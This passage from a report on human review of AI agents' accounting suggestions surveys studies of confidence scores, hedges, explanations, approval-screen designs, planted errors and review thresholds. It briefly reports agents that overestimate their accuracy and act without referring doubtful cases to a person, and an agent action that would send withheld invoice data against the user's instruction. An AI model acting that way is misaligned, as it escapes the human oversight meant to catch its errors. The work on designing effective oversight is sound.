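Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem. Their AI's confidence score was informative, since 7 of its 8 mistakes in each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 it was less confident about. For those 25, one version of the screen highlighted evidence for both answers instead of one. People then agreed with the AI less often, as the researchers had hoped, but they didn't become more accurate overall. The AI was right about 18 of the 25, and people couldn't tell from a low score alone which 7 were wrong. Junior accountants who accept low-scoring suggestions may have the same difficulty.

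One small study is more favourable to confidence scores. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support for planning meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants for each. Participants who saw the AI's confidence became more accurate. But the AI was correct about 78% of the time, so they could have improved partly by accepting more of its answers. The paper is less helpful on explanations because it attributes improved accuracy to written ones in the abstract but to visual ones in the results section.

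### A confident choice between lookalikes

An agent's confidence score also may not drop when a clerk most needs a warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24. When lookalikes of the right piece replaced clearly different ones, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the AI's stated uncertainty hardly changed. The AI often switched to a lookalike and was about as sure of that choice as it had been of the right one.

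An invoice that fits two open orders is a similar problem. If accounting agents behave the same way, a second order for 500 brackets would make the agent more likely to be wrong without lowering its confidence score much. This needs testing, because pictures of puzzle pieces are very different from ledger entries. Ordinary software can count how many open orders fit an invoice, so a company doesn't have to rely on the agent's score here.

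How the software obtains the score also matters. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it produces, and Poelitz and colleagues first used these probabilities as the score. For GPT-4.1, the average was 97%, although the model picked the right piece only 53% of the time. When they asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, its average confidence in its choice fell to 55%, close to its actual accuracy. But the AUROC was about 65% with either method, so the second score was no better at separating wrong choices from right ones.

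### Doubt expressed in words

An agent can express doubt with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" instead of a number, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on 96% of answers that began with "I am certain it's" and 4% of those that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on 68% of answers introduced with "I'm fairly sure" but only 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure", which most people would take to mean the same thing.

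A hedge is useful only if the agent attaches it to suggestions that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, split into five groups of just over 40. They showed participants recordings from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept the AI's choice of piece, which was right in only 36% of cases. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to judge from the AI's message.

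| What people had to go on | Accepted correct choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices only | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

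With the original message, people couldn't tell correct choices from wrong ones at all. A precise description let them compare the chosen piece with the one requested, so they caught many more errors without rejecting more correct choices. Adding hedges to the wrong choices helped further, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they already knew which choices were wrong.

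When the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance fell by about 18 percentage points for correct choices and 7 for wrong ones, compared with the description alone. The groups were too small to be certain that these hedges made people worse at telling correct choices from wrong ones, but there is no sign that they helped.

The hedges failed because the AI placed them little better than at random. Of the choices it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all its choices. When the AI hedged a correct choice, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. People also accepted slightly more of the errors that had no hedge, 62% compared with 56%. This may be chance, or people who have seen some warnings may take the absence of one as reassurance.

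### What makes an explanation convincing

If most explanations contained some sign of whether the answer was right, reviewers could learn to look for it. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied which signs people use in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). They organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams. On many questions, a team answered on its own, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

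The researchers tested how well each of 57 features of the explanations, by itself, predicted whether the AI's answer was correct and whether the team chose it. Understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning with 72%. The teams' choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations (70%) and overlapping words (63%). Whether the explanation rested on specific evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and the teams' choices.

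Players may not be entirely to blame for this mismatch. A language model rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and it may have given higher ratings when it could identify the answer as correct. Players who don't know the answer can't use it to judge an explanation, but they can easily spot a quotation. The study also didn't vary the explanations at random, so something other than the quotations may have persuaded players. Still, a quotation could mislead a clerk. For example, a line from the supplier's email about "500 steel brackets" looks like solid evidence for a match, even though it fits both plants' orders.

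When people and AI disagreed in the tournament, choosing an answer by its confidence score was barely better than chance. In one question, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. Different developers had built the systems, and nothing ensured that 90% meant the same in each. A company that uses agents from several vendors can't assume that their scores are comparable either.

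### When two AIs agree

The players paid more attention to whether the two AIs agreed than to confidence scores. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. The reason was agreement between the AIs in 55% of these decisions and a confidence score in only 2%.

Agreement between two AIs can be good evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and they make their mistakes independently. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they will be right in 64 out of 68 cases, or 94%. But if they always make the same mistakes, they will always agree and still be right only 80% of the time, so the second AI reassures the reviewer without adding any evidence.

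In the tournament, teams switched to the AIs' answer 82% of the time when both gave the same correct one. Teams gave up a correct first answer only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one. Even one AI could mislead a team by agreeing with it. When one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other gave the correct answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall.

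Despite these failures, the teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers, and the teams improved during the tournament at choosing between AIs that disagreed. They were experts who wanted to win, and they discussed each answer. A clerk working alone through two hundred invoices would probably give less thought to whether two agents had reached the same answer independently.

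Two agents in the same company often won't have reached their conclusions independently, because they may run on the same language model or read the same incomplete record. A second agent is a useful check on an invoice only if it looks at something the first one didn't, such as the delivery address.

### Recommendations without a known right answer

Nobody can calibrate a confidence score for a recommendation without being able to establish whether it was right, as with the advice to dispute €80 with an important supplier. An agent can still give such advice a high score. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* that a model may state high confidence but reverse its recommendation when someone asks again or rewords the question.

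One proposed test measures how much a question can change before the recommendation changes. The software first repeats the question, then rewords it or reorders the options, then adds realistic details, and finally moves to a broader or related situation. A recommendation has no real support if it changes when the software merely repeats or rewords the question, and conditional support if it changes only when the software adds a detail.

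This could be more useful to a reviewer than a percentage. If the agent recommends disputing the €80 but changes its recommendation when told that no other company can supply the brackets, the reviewer knows which fact to check. In a trial with 100 recommendations, people agreed more on those that survived more of the tests. This was true for all seven models, and clearly for six. But people can agree on a bad recommendation, and a model can be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc tested whether their categories behave as the theory predicts, but not whether reviewers make better decisions with them.

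### What professionals prefer to see

Companies often choose what to show reviewers by asking them what they prefer. Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, researchers at SAP, did this in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026). They showed 107 professionals pairs of prototype screens for an agent that plans how to load trucks, and asked which screen they preferred. The screens varied in three ways, and the professionals made 1,139 choices.

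| Feature of the screen | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Status, next steps, data sources and reasoning instead of a loading indicator | 37.8 percentage points |
| A warning on recommendations with low confidence | 22.5 percentage points |
| A button to stop or pause the agent | 5.1 percentage points |

The effect of the stop button was small enough to be due to chance. But in an earlier survey for the same project, 22 professionals ranked human control as the most important quality of an agent, and people interviewed stressed the need to be able to stop one. The format may explain some of the difference. People comparing two pictures of a screen have no agent to stop, but they can immediately see a detailed account of the agent's reasoning, which looks informative. Some respondents worked at SAP, and all had experience with AI at work, so newcomers might choose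 differently.

The experiment measured preference, not whether people could find an error in a loading plan. In other studies, the kind of help people preferred didn't always make them more accurate. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated how well Theta justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, its correct answers averaged 5.52 and its wrong ones 5.51. When Theta was wrong, people were most often right if they saw sources without an explanation, a format they rated lower. Among people who judged beer reviews for Bansal and colleagues, 70% found the AI's help useful when a person had chosen phrases to highlight as an explanation, compared with 57% when the AI's answer came with only a score. The highlights didn't make people reliably more accurate.

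Professionals may have good reasons to want an agent's reasoning and data sources, such as answering a customer's question about a shipment. SAP could use the same prototype screens to test whether this information also helps them catch mistakes. It could include some loading plans with known errors and count how many wrong and correct plans people reject with each version.

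## Changes to the approval step that make people more selective

SAP could use the same kind of test to compare versions of the approval step, such as one that requires reviewers to do something before they can click "approve". Many such changes make people reject more suggestions, both right and wrong. A useful change raises the catch rate more than the false rejection rate.

### Writing down a reason

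Requiring reviewers to write a reason for each decision produces the clearest improvement. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment with 129 students on a data science course in the United States. Each student wrote a short proposal for a study, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. About half the students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The others also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

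| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time among the other students | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

When students had to give reasons, the catch rate rose from 35% to 59% and the false rejection rate didn't rise. These averages imply that d′ increased from about 0.5 to about 1.3. Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer of each of the four kinds of flawed suggestion, so the result doesn't depend on one obvious kind of mistake.

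Extra clicks alone don't seem to have helped. A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Almost the same share of students accepted all eight when they had to decide on each one separately. A company that replaces an "approve all" button with 140 separate buttons may gain very little.

It is less clear why the reasons helped. Writing takes time, and a request for a reason also suggests that something may be wrong. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone would have lowered acceptance of the sound suggestions too. That rules out students simply becoming less willing to accept any suggestion, but suspicion could also have made them read more carefully.

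Many of the reasons were poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason for several decisions. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it only because it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, and they could have rejected sound evidence for the same reasons.

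The students knew what they wanted their own proposals to say, whereas a clerk approves other people's purchases. They also made only eight decisions, and half the suggestions were flawed. A clerk with two hundred invoices, nearly all of them correct, might soon paste "matches order" into every box. She could also write it in good faith after checking an invoice against the wrong plant's order. Having to give a reason makes people use what they know, but it doesn't help if they don't know that a second order exists. However, the students' work was ungraded, and people who are accountable for their decisions might put more effort into their reasons.

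A company that asks reviewers for reasons should ask for them on approvals as well as rejections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Software that requires an explanation only for rejections discourages corrections in the same way, because rejecting a suggestion then takes more effort than approving it.

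### Questions about the agent's plan

A more specific question might direct people's attention better than an empty box. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who each reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

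Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. It did clearly better than the "what if" question, but the "what if" group accepted more flawed work than any other group, including the one with no question. The difference between the assumptions group and the group with no question could be due to chance.

The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, puts the four groups in the reverse order, with the assumptions group the least accurate. It also reverses which tasks were harder. These reversals may mean that the analysis counted wrong answers as right, in which case it would favour the question about assumptions. As published, the two analyses are hard to reconcile, so the experiment is weak evidence for either question. Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful.

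Asking a clerk which order the agent assumed an invoice belongs to is still promising, because it directs the clerk to the assumption that might be wrong. But nobody in this experiment reviewed accounting work.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Questions of this kind are examples of cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before they act. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists do this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment that much later work builds on. They analysed results from 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

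Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. These designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
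| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to about 67%. People rejected the AI's errors 16 percentage points more often but were accurate about 5 points less often when it was right, which is a modest improvement in selectivity.

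A delay doesn't help with every kind of error. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets in an earlier search experiment.

### Combining answers reached separately

If people are poor at telling good advice from bad, a company could stop showing them the advice. In the method that *Beyond AI advice* tests, a person and an AI answer the same question independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without the AI's influence. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and they make their mistakes independently, the combination is right with probability:

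p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI.

Suppose that each clerk picks the right one of two possible orders for an invoice 90% of the time, and the agent does so 95% of the time. If a second clerk decides whenever the first clerk and the agent disagree, the final choice would be right 98.1% of the time, and the second clerk would have to look at 14% of the invoices. These figures assume that the clerks and the agent make mistakes independently. If neither the first clerk nor the agent knows that the correct order exists, they will both pick the wrong one, and the invoice won't go to the second clerk.

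The researchers tested the rule on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They calculated what the rule would have decided using answers people had given without AI. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than showing people the advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

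However, this gain came entirely from making better use of correct AI answers. The rule reached the correct answer about 10 percentage points more often than people with advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. People who saw correct advice that contradicted them adopted it 34% of the time, whereas a second person who hadn't seen it sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the advice was wrong, people kept their own correct answers 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time.

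The rule therefore reduces false rejections but also lowers the catch rate. It suits a workplace where experts often ignore a good system. At an approval step like Karin's, where the reviewer already accepts 97% of correct suggestions, there are few false rejections to remove.

Many workplaces can't use it. The first person has to do the whole task, so the company loses most of the labour that the agent was supposed to save. The answers must also be comparable, which is easy for "plant A or plant B" but not for a plan or a letter to a supplier. People must be reasonably good at the task on their own, too. In the data on fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than guessing, the formula reaches only 69% accuracy, compared with 87% for the AI alone.

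The result also depends on the skill of the second person, who settles disagreements. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people did better under the rule than with advice when the second person was an average or strong performer, but worse when the second person was a weak one. A company with one experienced accountant should therefore have her settle disagreements rather than make the first match.

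### Stating what an action would do

An approval screen can also gather the facts a reviewer needs. The request to send report.csv to an auditor looked harmless because nothing in it showed that the file contained invoice lines the user wanted to withhold. Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that puts the user's original instruction at the top, word for word. Below it are the exact action, the file's history and a sentence connecting them, which states that the file was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind this sentence. The screen leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the instruction.

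Twenty people used each of four versions. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.5 |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
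| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

The consequence screen raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points and the false rejection rate by 6 compared with the short description, so people became more selective as well as stricter. Most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points lower to 4 points higher with the consequence screen than with the log.

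The arrangement made no difference to unsafe actions that depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 out of 30 of these with the log and 7 out of 30 with the consequence screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files on its way to the auditor. All the consequence statements in the test were correct, and Hossain and colleagues say the next study should find out whether people notice wrong ones. People could easily come to read only the confident sentence above the buttons.

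For the brackets, the sentence would be "Approving this will charge plant A for goods delivered to plant B", which is clear even to a clerk who doesn't suspect a second order.

### Planted errors

A company can also try to keep reviewers alert throughout the day by adding errors to the queue. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners then see threats more often and get frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are very rare.

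Becker and colleagues tested the principle in four experiments in which students looked for a letter among similar shapes. In ordinary trials, each kind of target appeared only 10% of the time. The researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, usually followed by feedback that circled it. In the last experiment, the share of ordinary targets that people found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%, so people had not simply become more willing to report a target.

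When people had to look for both a T and an O, and the researchers planted only one of them, people got better at finding that one but not the other. Eye tracking suggests this happened because they looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often. A company that plants only wrong quantities should therefore expect its clerks to get better at spotting wrong quantities, but not necessarily at spotting invoices on the wrong factory's order.

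Planted targets helped even without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common. Feedback appeared to matter more for the kind of target that the researchers planted less often. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because without it, people don't learn that they missed a planted target.

These experiments used 50 planted targets for every 150 or 250 ordinary trials. At that rate, a clerk who reviews 200 invoices a day would have to review 40 to 67 extra ones. Nobody has shown how few planted invoices would be enough in an office. Airports have used planted threats for years. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that used them, but the US government keeps its performance data secret.

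Planted errors can also measure the catch rate, provided they are as hard to spot as real ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted wrong scores in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the scores that were wrong by 2 points, 41% of those wrong by 3 and 55% of those wrong by 4. A company that plants only large errors would overestimate its reviewers' catch rate.

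Seeing more errors may also put people off the agent. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people would pay an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool again after seeing it make one error, and $0.21 after seeing it make five. A clerk who blames the agent for planted errors might start rejecting its correct matches. Telling her that an error was planted as soon as she has ruled on it should reduce this risk, and the software has to tell her then anyway to keep the false entry out of the ledger.

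### Finding out which decisions were right

Feedback on real decisions would avoid the need for fake ones. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted their reliance on an assistant to match its accuracy. Such feedback is useful when an agent is much better or worse than its reviewers think, but it doesn't show a clerk which matches to reject.

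Feedback can also teach people to tell cases apart. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people saw pairs of texts and had to say which one an AI had written. Those who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Becoming more willing to say "AI" couldn't have produced this gain, because every pair contained one text of each kind. Some people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept using a rule that didn't work.

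General statistics about an AI's past performance seem less useful to reviewers than the answer to a particular case. In the meal-planning experiment by Chen and colleagues, seeing the AI's past performance apparently led people to rely on it more even when it was wrong.

Clerks seldom find out whether the matches they approved were correct. When a plant manager finds a charge for another plant's brackets, someone could send the invoice and both orders to the clerk who approved the match. This would take a few minutes and show her exactly what she had missed, though she would learn little about errors that nobody finds.

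### Breaks and long queues

The evidence that rest reduces careless approvals is poor. In *Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015), 25 students judged 1,000 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person and half two different people. The students recognised just over 80% of the mismatches at first but only about half by the end, and they called more and more pairs a match. A five-minute break after every 200 pairs made no measurable difference, and moving to another room didn't help in a second experiment.

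Specialists reading mammograms at work did not show this decline. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 specialists read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women. The share of cancers the specialists found didn't fall over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also worked faster as they went on, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case. Their ability to tell which women had cancer stayed about the same, so they had probably just become less willing to recall women in doubtful cases.

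The specialists and students are hard to compare because the specialists chose their own pace and breaks and knew that a missed cancer could be fatal, while the students had nothing at stake and saw each pair five times. Professionals may also show a smaller decline, since a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss found slightly fewer detected cancers as sessions went on.

The closest test of shorter queues is an airport study. Screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time detected about the same share of planted threats as those who worked for up to 60 minutes and could stop when they wanted. A company that makes clerks rest for five minutes after every 50 invoices therefore has little reason to expect them to catch more errors, especially if they have to hurry afterwards to finish the same number by the end of the day. Compulsory breaks or shorter sessions may still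 be good for staff.

### The price of one more caught error

This rough comparison assumes that the changes in these experiments would carry over to 1,000 invoice matches, 50 of them wrong. It also assumes that a clerk's hour costs €40 and each false rejection costs €5. The time for the forcing designs comes from the version with a 30-second wait.

| Change | Extra errors caught | Extra correct matches rejected | Extra time | Cost per extra error caught |
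|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 12 | None | 6 hours | About €20 |
| Consequence screen instead of a short description | 15 | 55 | 5 hours | About €30 |
| Forcing designs | 8 | About 50 | 8 hours | About €70 |

The order means little because the three experiments used different people and tasks, but the amounts are more informative. Spending €20 or €30 to stop an error is good value if an accountant would need half a day to trace and correct it, but not if the error is a rounding difference.

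These estimates are probably too favourable, because a quarter to a half of the suggestions in the experiments were wrong, and reviewers who see fewer errors are likely to make less effort. Even with the same effort, the cost of each extra error caught would rise as the agent improved. If only 10 matches in 1,000 were wrong, reviewers who wrote reasons would catch two or three more errors for the same six hours of work, at about €100 per extra error.

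It is harder to judge how much irritation matters. People rated the workload of the consequence screen at 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the short description. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so staff preferences are a poor guide here too.

But a version of the approval step that staff resent may not work for long either. Many users of Claude Code turned off its permission prompts when they could. A clerk who has to write a reason can't turn off that requirement, but she can enter the same two words every time. Her manager could see this in the log.

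## Which suggestions should reach a person

A clerk who enters the same two-word response on two hundred invoices a day might do better work if she saw only the twenty that most need review. Choosing those twenty means comparing the time each review takes with the harm it could prevent.

### When a review pays

If nobody reviews a suggestion that has a chance e of being wrong, and it is wrong, the company loses L. A reviewer with catch rate c saves e × c × L on average. The review costs k in time. It also stops a correct suggestion in a share (1 − e) × f of cases, and each false rejection costs G in late payment or repeated work. The review therefore pays if:

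e × c × L > k + (1 − e) × f × G

Suppose 5% of the agent's matches are wrong, a review costs €1 (a minute and a half at €40 an hour), and a false rejection costs €5.

| | Karin | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | 3% | 6% |
| Cost per review, including false rejections | €1.14 | €1.29 |
| Average saving if a wrong match costs €400 | €2.72 | €12.00 |
| Average saving if a wrong match costs €100 | €0.68 | €3.00 |
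| Loss at which the review breaks even | €168 | €43 |

Karin's review is worth its cost if a wrong match costs €400 but not if it costs €100, while Tomas's is worth it in both cases. To decide whether to review a match that would cost €100 if wrong, the company has to know who would review it.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule for an agent that can act or ask a person. The agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If asking costs €1 and an error costs €400, the threshold is 99.75%. This assumes the person's answer is correct. With the reviewers' actual rates, the threshold falls to 99.5% for Tomas and 97.9% for Karin, so the poorer reviewer should see fewer cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for reviewer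 errors by also subtracting from the threshold the chance that an entry is still wrong after a person has checked it.

The review cost k includes wages and the delay to everything else waiting for the reviewer, which *Queue & AI* (2026) adds. This delay raises the level of risk at which a review is worthwhile, so a check that was worthwhile a week earlier may not be at the end of the month, when more work is waiting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow when agents produce more work, so a busier agent lengthens the queue and raises k. Once a review is worthwhile, the time worth spending on it grows with the logarithm of the risk, so each doubling of the risk justifies the same number of extra seconds.

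### Mistakes that the company can undo

The loss L is usually smaller than the amount on the invoice. A company that pays €80 too much to a regular supplier can deduct it from the next bill. If people discover a share u of errors in time and correct each for R, and every other error costs D, then:

L = u × R + (1 − u) × D

If an error that isn't discovered in time costs €400 (D), a correction costs €20, and 80% of errors are discovered in time, the expected loss per error (L) falls to €96. Karin's review then no longer saves more than it costs, but Tomas's still does.

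But an error that is easy to reverse can still do its full damage if nobody notices it. Moving a charge from one plant to the other takes a minute, but if no one sees that it is in the wrong place, u is close to zero. A company that pays a fraudster may discover the mistake the next day and still not get the money back.

Some errors also do harm beyond the money directly lost. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, argue that organisations face extra consequences when AI makes mistakes a person wouldn't have made. For example, a 2023 study found that cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven taxis. About a week later, one of them dragged a pedestrian along the road, which a human driver would probably not have done. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and General Motors later gave up the business. Similarly,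 if an agent pays an obviously fake invoice, the company could lose its auditor's confidence as well as the money.

Errors can also cause further errors. If the agent attaches plant B's invoice to plant A's order, only plant B's order is still open when plant A's invoice arrives, and the agent may well attach the invoice to that order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect. If errors don't spread, a company should review either all actions of a given kind or none, but if they do, reviewing some can be best even when the expected harm from one action is less than the cost of a review. In the book's example, the company should review about a fifth of actions when the harm is roughly a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80%. Those shares depend on an assumed rate of spread, which few companies could estimate.

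### A better agent and the rare large loss

If a new version of the agent gets only 0.5% of matches wrong, Tomas's review is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than €433, and Karin's only above about €1,690. A typical mistake costs €400, so the company would seem to have good reason to drop the approval step.

But the average loss can be misleading. Suppose that among 1,000 invoices, a mistake would cost €100 on 990 of them and €50,000 on the other ten, perhaps because those ten pay new suppliers abroad. The average is €599, so it appears worthwhile for Tomas to review every invoice, which would save about €500 more than it cost. Reviewing only the ten would save about €1,490 more than it cost, because reviewing the other 990 costs more than it saves.

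This assumes that Tomas would still catch 60% of errors when only one match in 200 is wrong, which is doubtful because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also assumes that the company can pick out the ten.

### Limits on the amount

The simplest way to choose which suggestions a person reviews is by dollar amount. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* describes an agent that approves employees' expenses under rules each customer sets. A cautious customer can require a person to review every expense above $50. Another can send people only the expenses the agent flags as suspect, as Ramp often does itself. Customers can also add dollar limits and lists of blocked sellers that the agent can't override. Ramp says the agent fully handles more than 65% of Ramp's own approvals, but it doesn't say how many of those approvals were right.

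Public auditors have weighed such limits for decades. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has a formula for deciding whether an agency may check only a sample of its payments. The agency compares the cost of examining every payment with the cost of examining a sample plus the losses from errors in the rest. The formula is close to the condition above, except that it assumes an examiner finds every error.

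The office that pays the US military's contractors asked to use samples to check certain payments of up to $500,000, and GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) rejects the request. At the time, agencies could use samples for payments up to $2,500 and had to examine all larger ones in advance. Under the higher limit, the office's independent review team, equivalent to 6.5 full-time staff, would have covered over 53% of the money instead of 6.5%.

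GAO found that the office's samples couldn't support its promised savings of $4.2 million a year, and that the number of available staff seemed to have determined the limit. The office should have first decided what error rate was acceptable. Of the payments the team had already reviewed, 13.4% contained at least one error. A company makes the same mistake when it sets its limit by how many invoices its clerks can manage.

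The amount is also a poor guide to the possible loss for many actions. Creating a supplier record involves no amount, but a wrong bank account in it can misdirect every later payment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) instead describes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. Someone still has to classify the actions correctly and keep the rules up to date.

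### Thresholds on confidence

SAP's Cash Application uses machine learning to match payments to invoices and sorts its proposed matches by confidence. According to SAP, it clears proposals above one threshold automatically and shows an accountant those between that threshold and a lower one. It doesn't show proposals below the lower threshold, so the accountant has to find the match without a suggestion. SAP offers the same kind of automatic clearing for matching outgoing payments to supplier invoices.

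If the software is confident in a wrong proposal, the proposal passes such a threshold and the accountant never sees it. SAP's *Step 5* offers a partial remedy, in which a company can have the software check its "very certain" proposals automatically. If a proposal fails, the software lowers the proposal's confidence rating so that it goes to a person.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models refer the right cases to a person. Eight models predicted real decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either acted or referred the case. From those choices, the researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy, which was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

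GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was close on average (80%, against an actual 78%), but it was 38 percentage points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some online comments. Some models acted without asking a person when they were right little more than half the time, while others usually asked even when they were right 90% of the time.

When the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for asking, GPT-5-mini made the better choice 65% of the time by default, and 87% of the time when the researchers told it the penalties and let it reason for longer. The models tested were small or older, so newer ones may do better, but a company that replaces the model behind its agent shouldn't assume that the old threshold still works.

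Ramp avoids numerical scores because, in its experience, language models almost always give 70–80%. Its agent chooses between "approve", "reject" and "needs review". In one case, it couldn't decide on a golf receipt that someone had attached to the wrong transaction, and explained why. These labels are easier to act on than a percentage, but an agent that mistakenly sees a clear match will still choose "approve".

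A single score for a whole invoice can also hide doubt about one entry. The agent may be almost certain of the supplier, date and amount but unsure which order the invoice belongs to, and an average of the four would still look reassuring. Lonkar therefore proposes separate requirements for critical entries, so that accuracy elsewhere can't make up for a weakness in one of them.

### An automated check before the person

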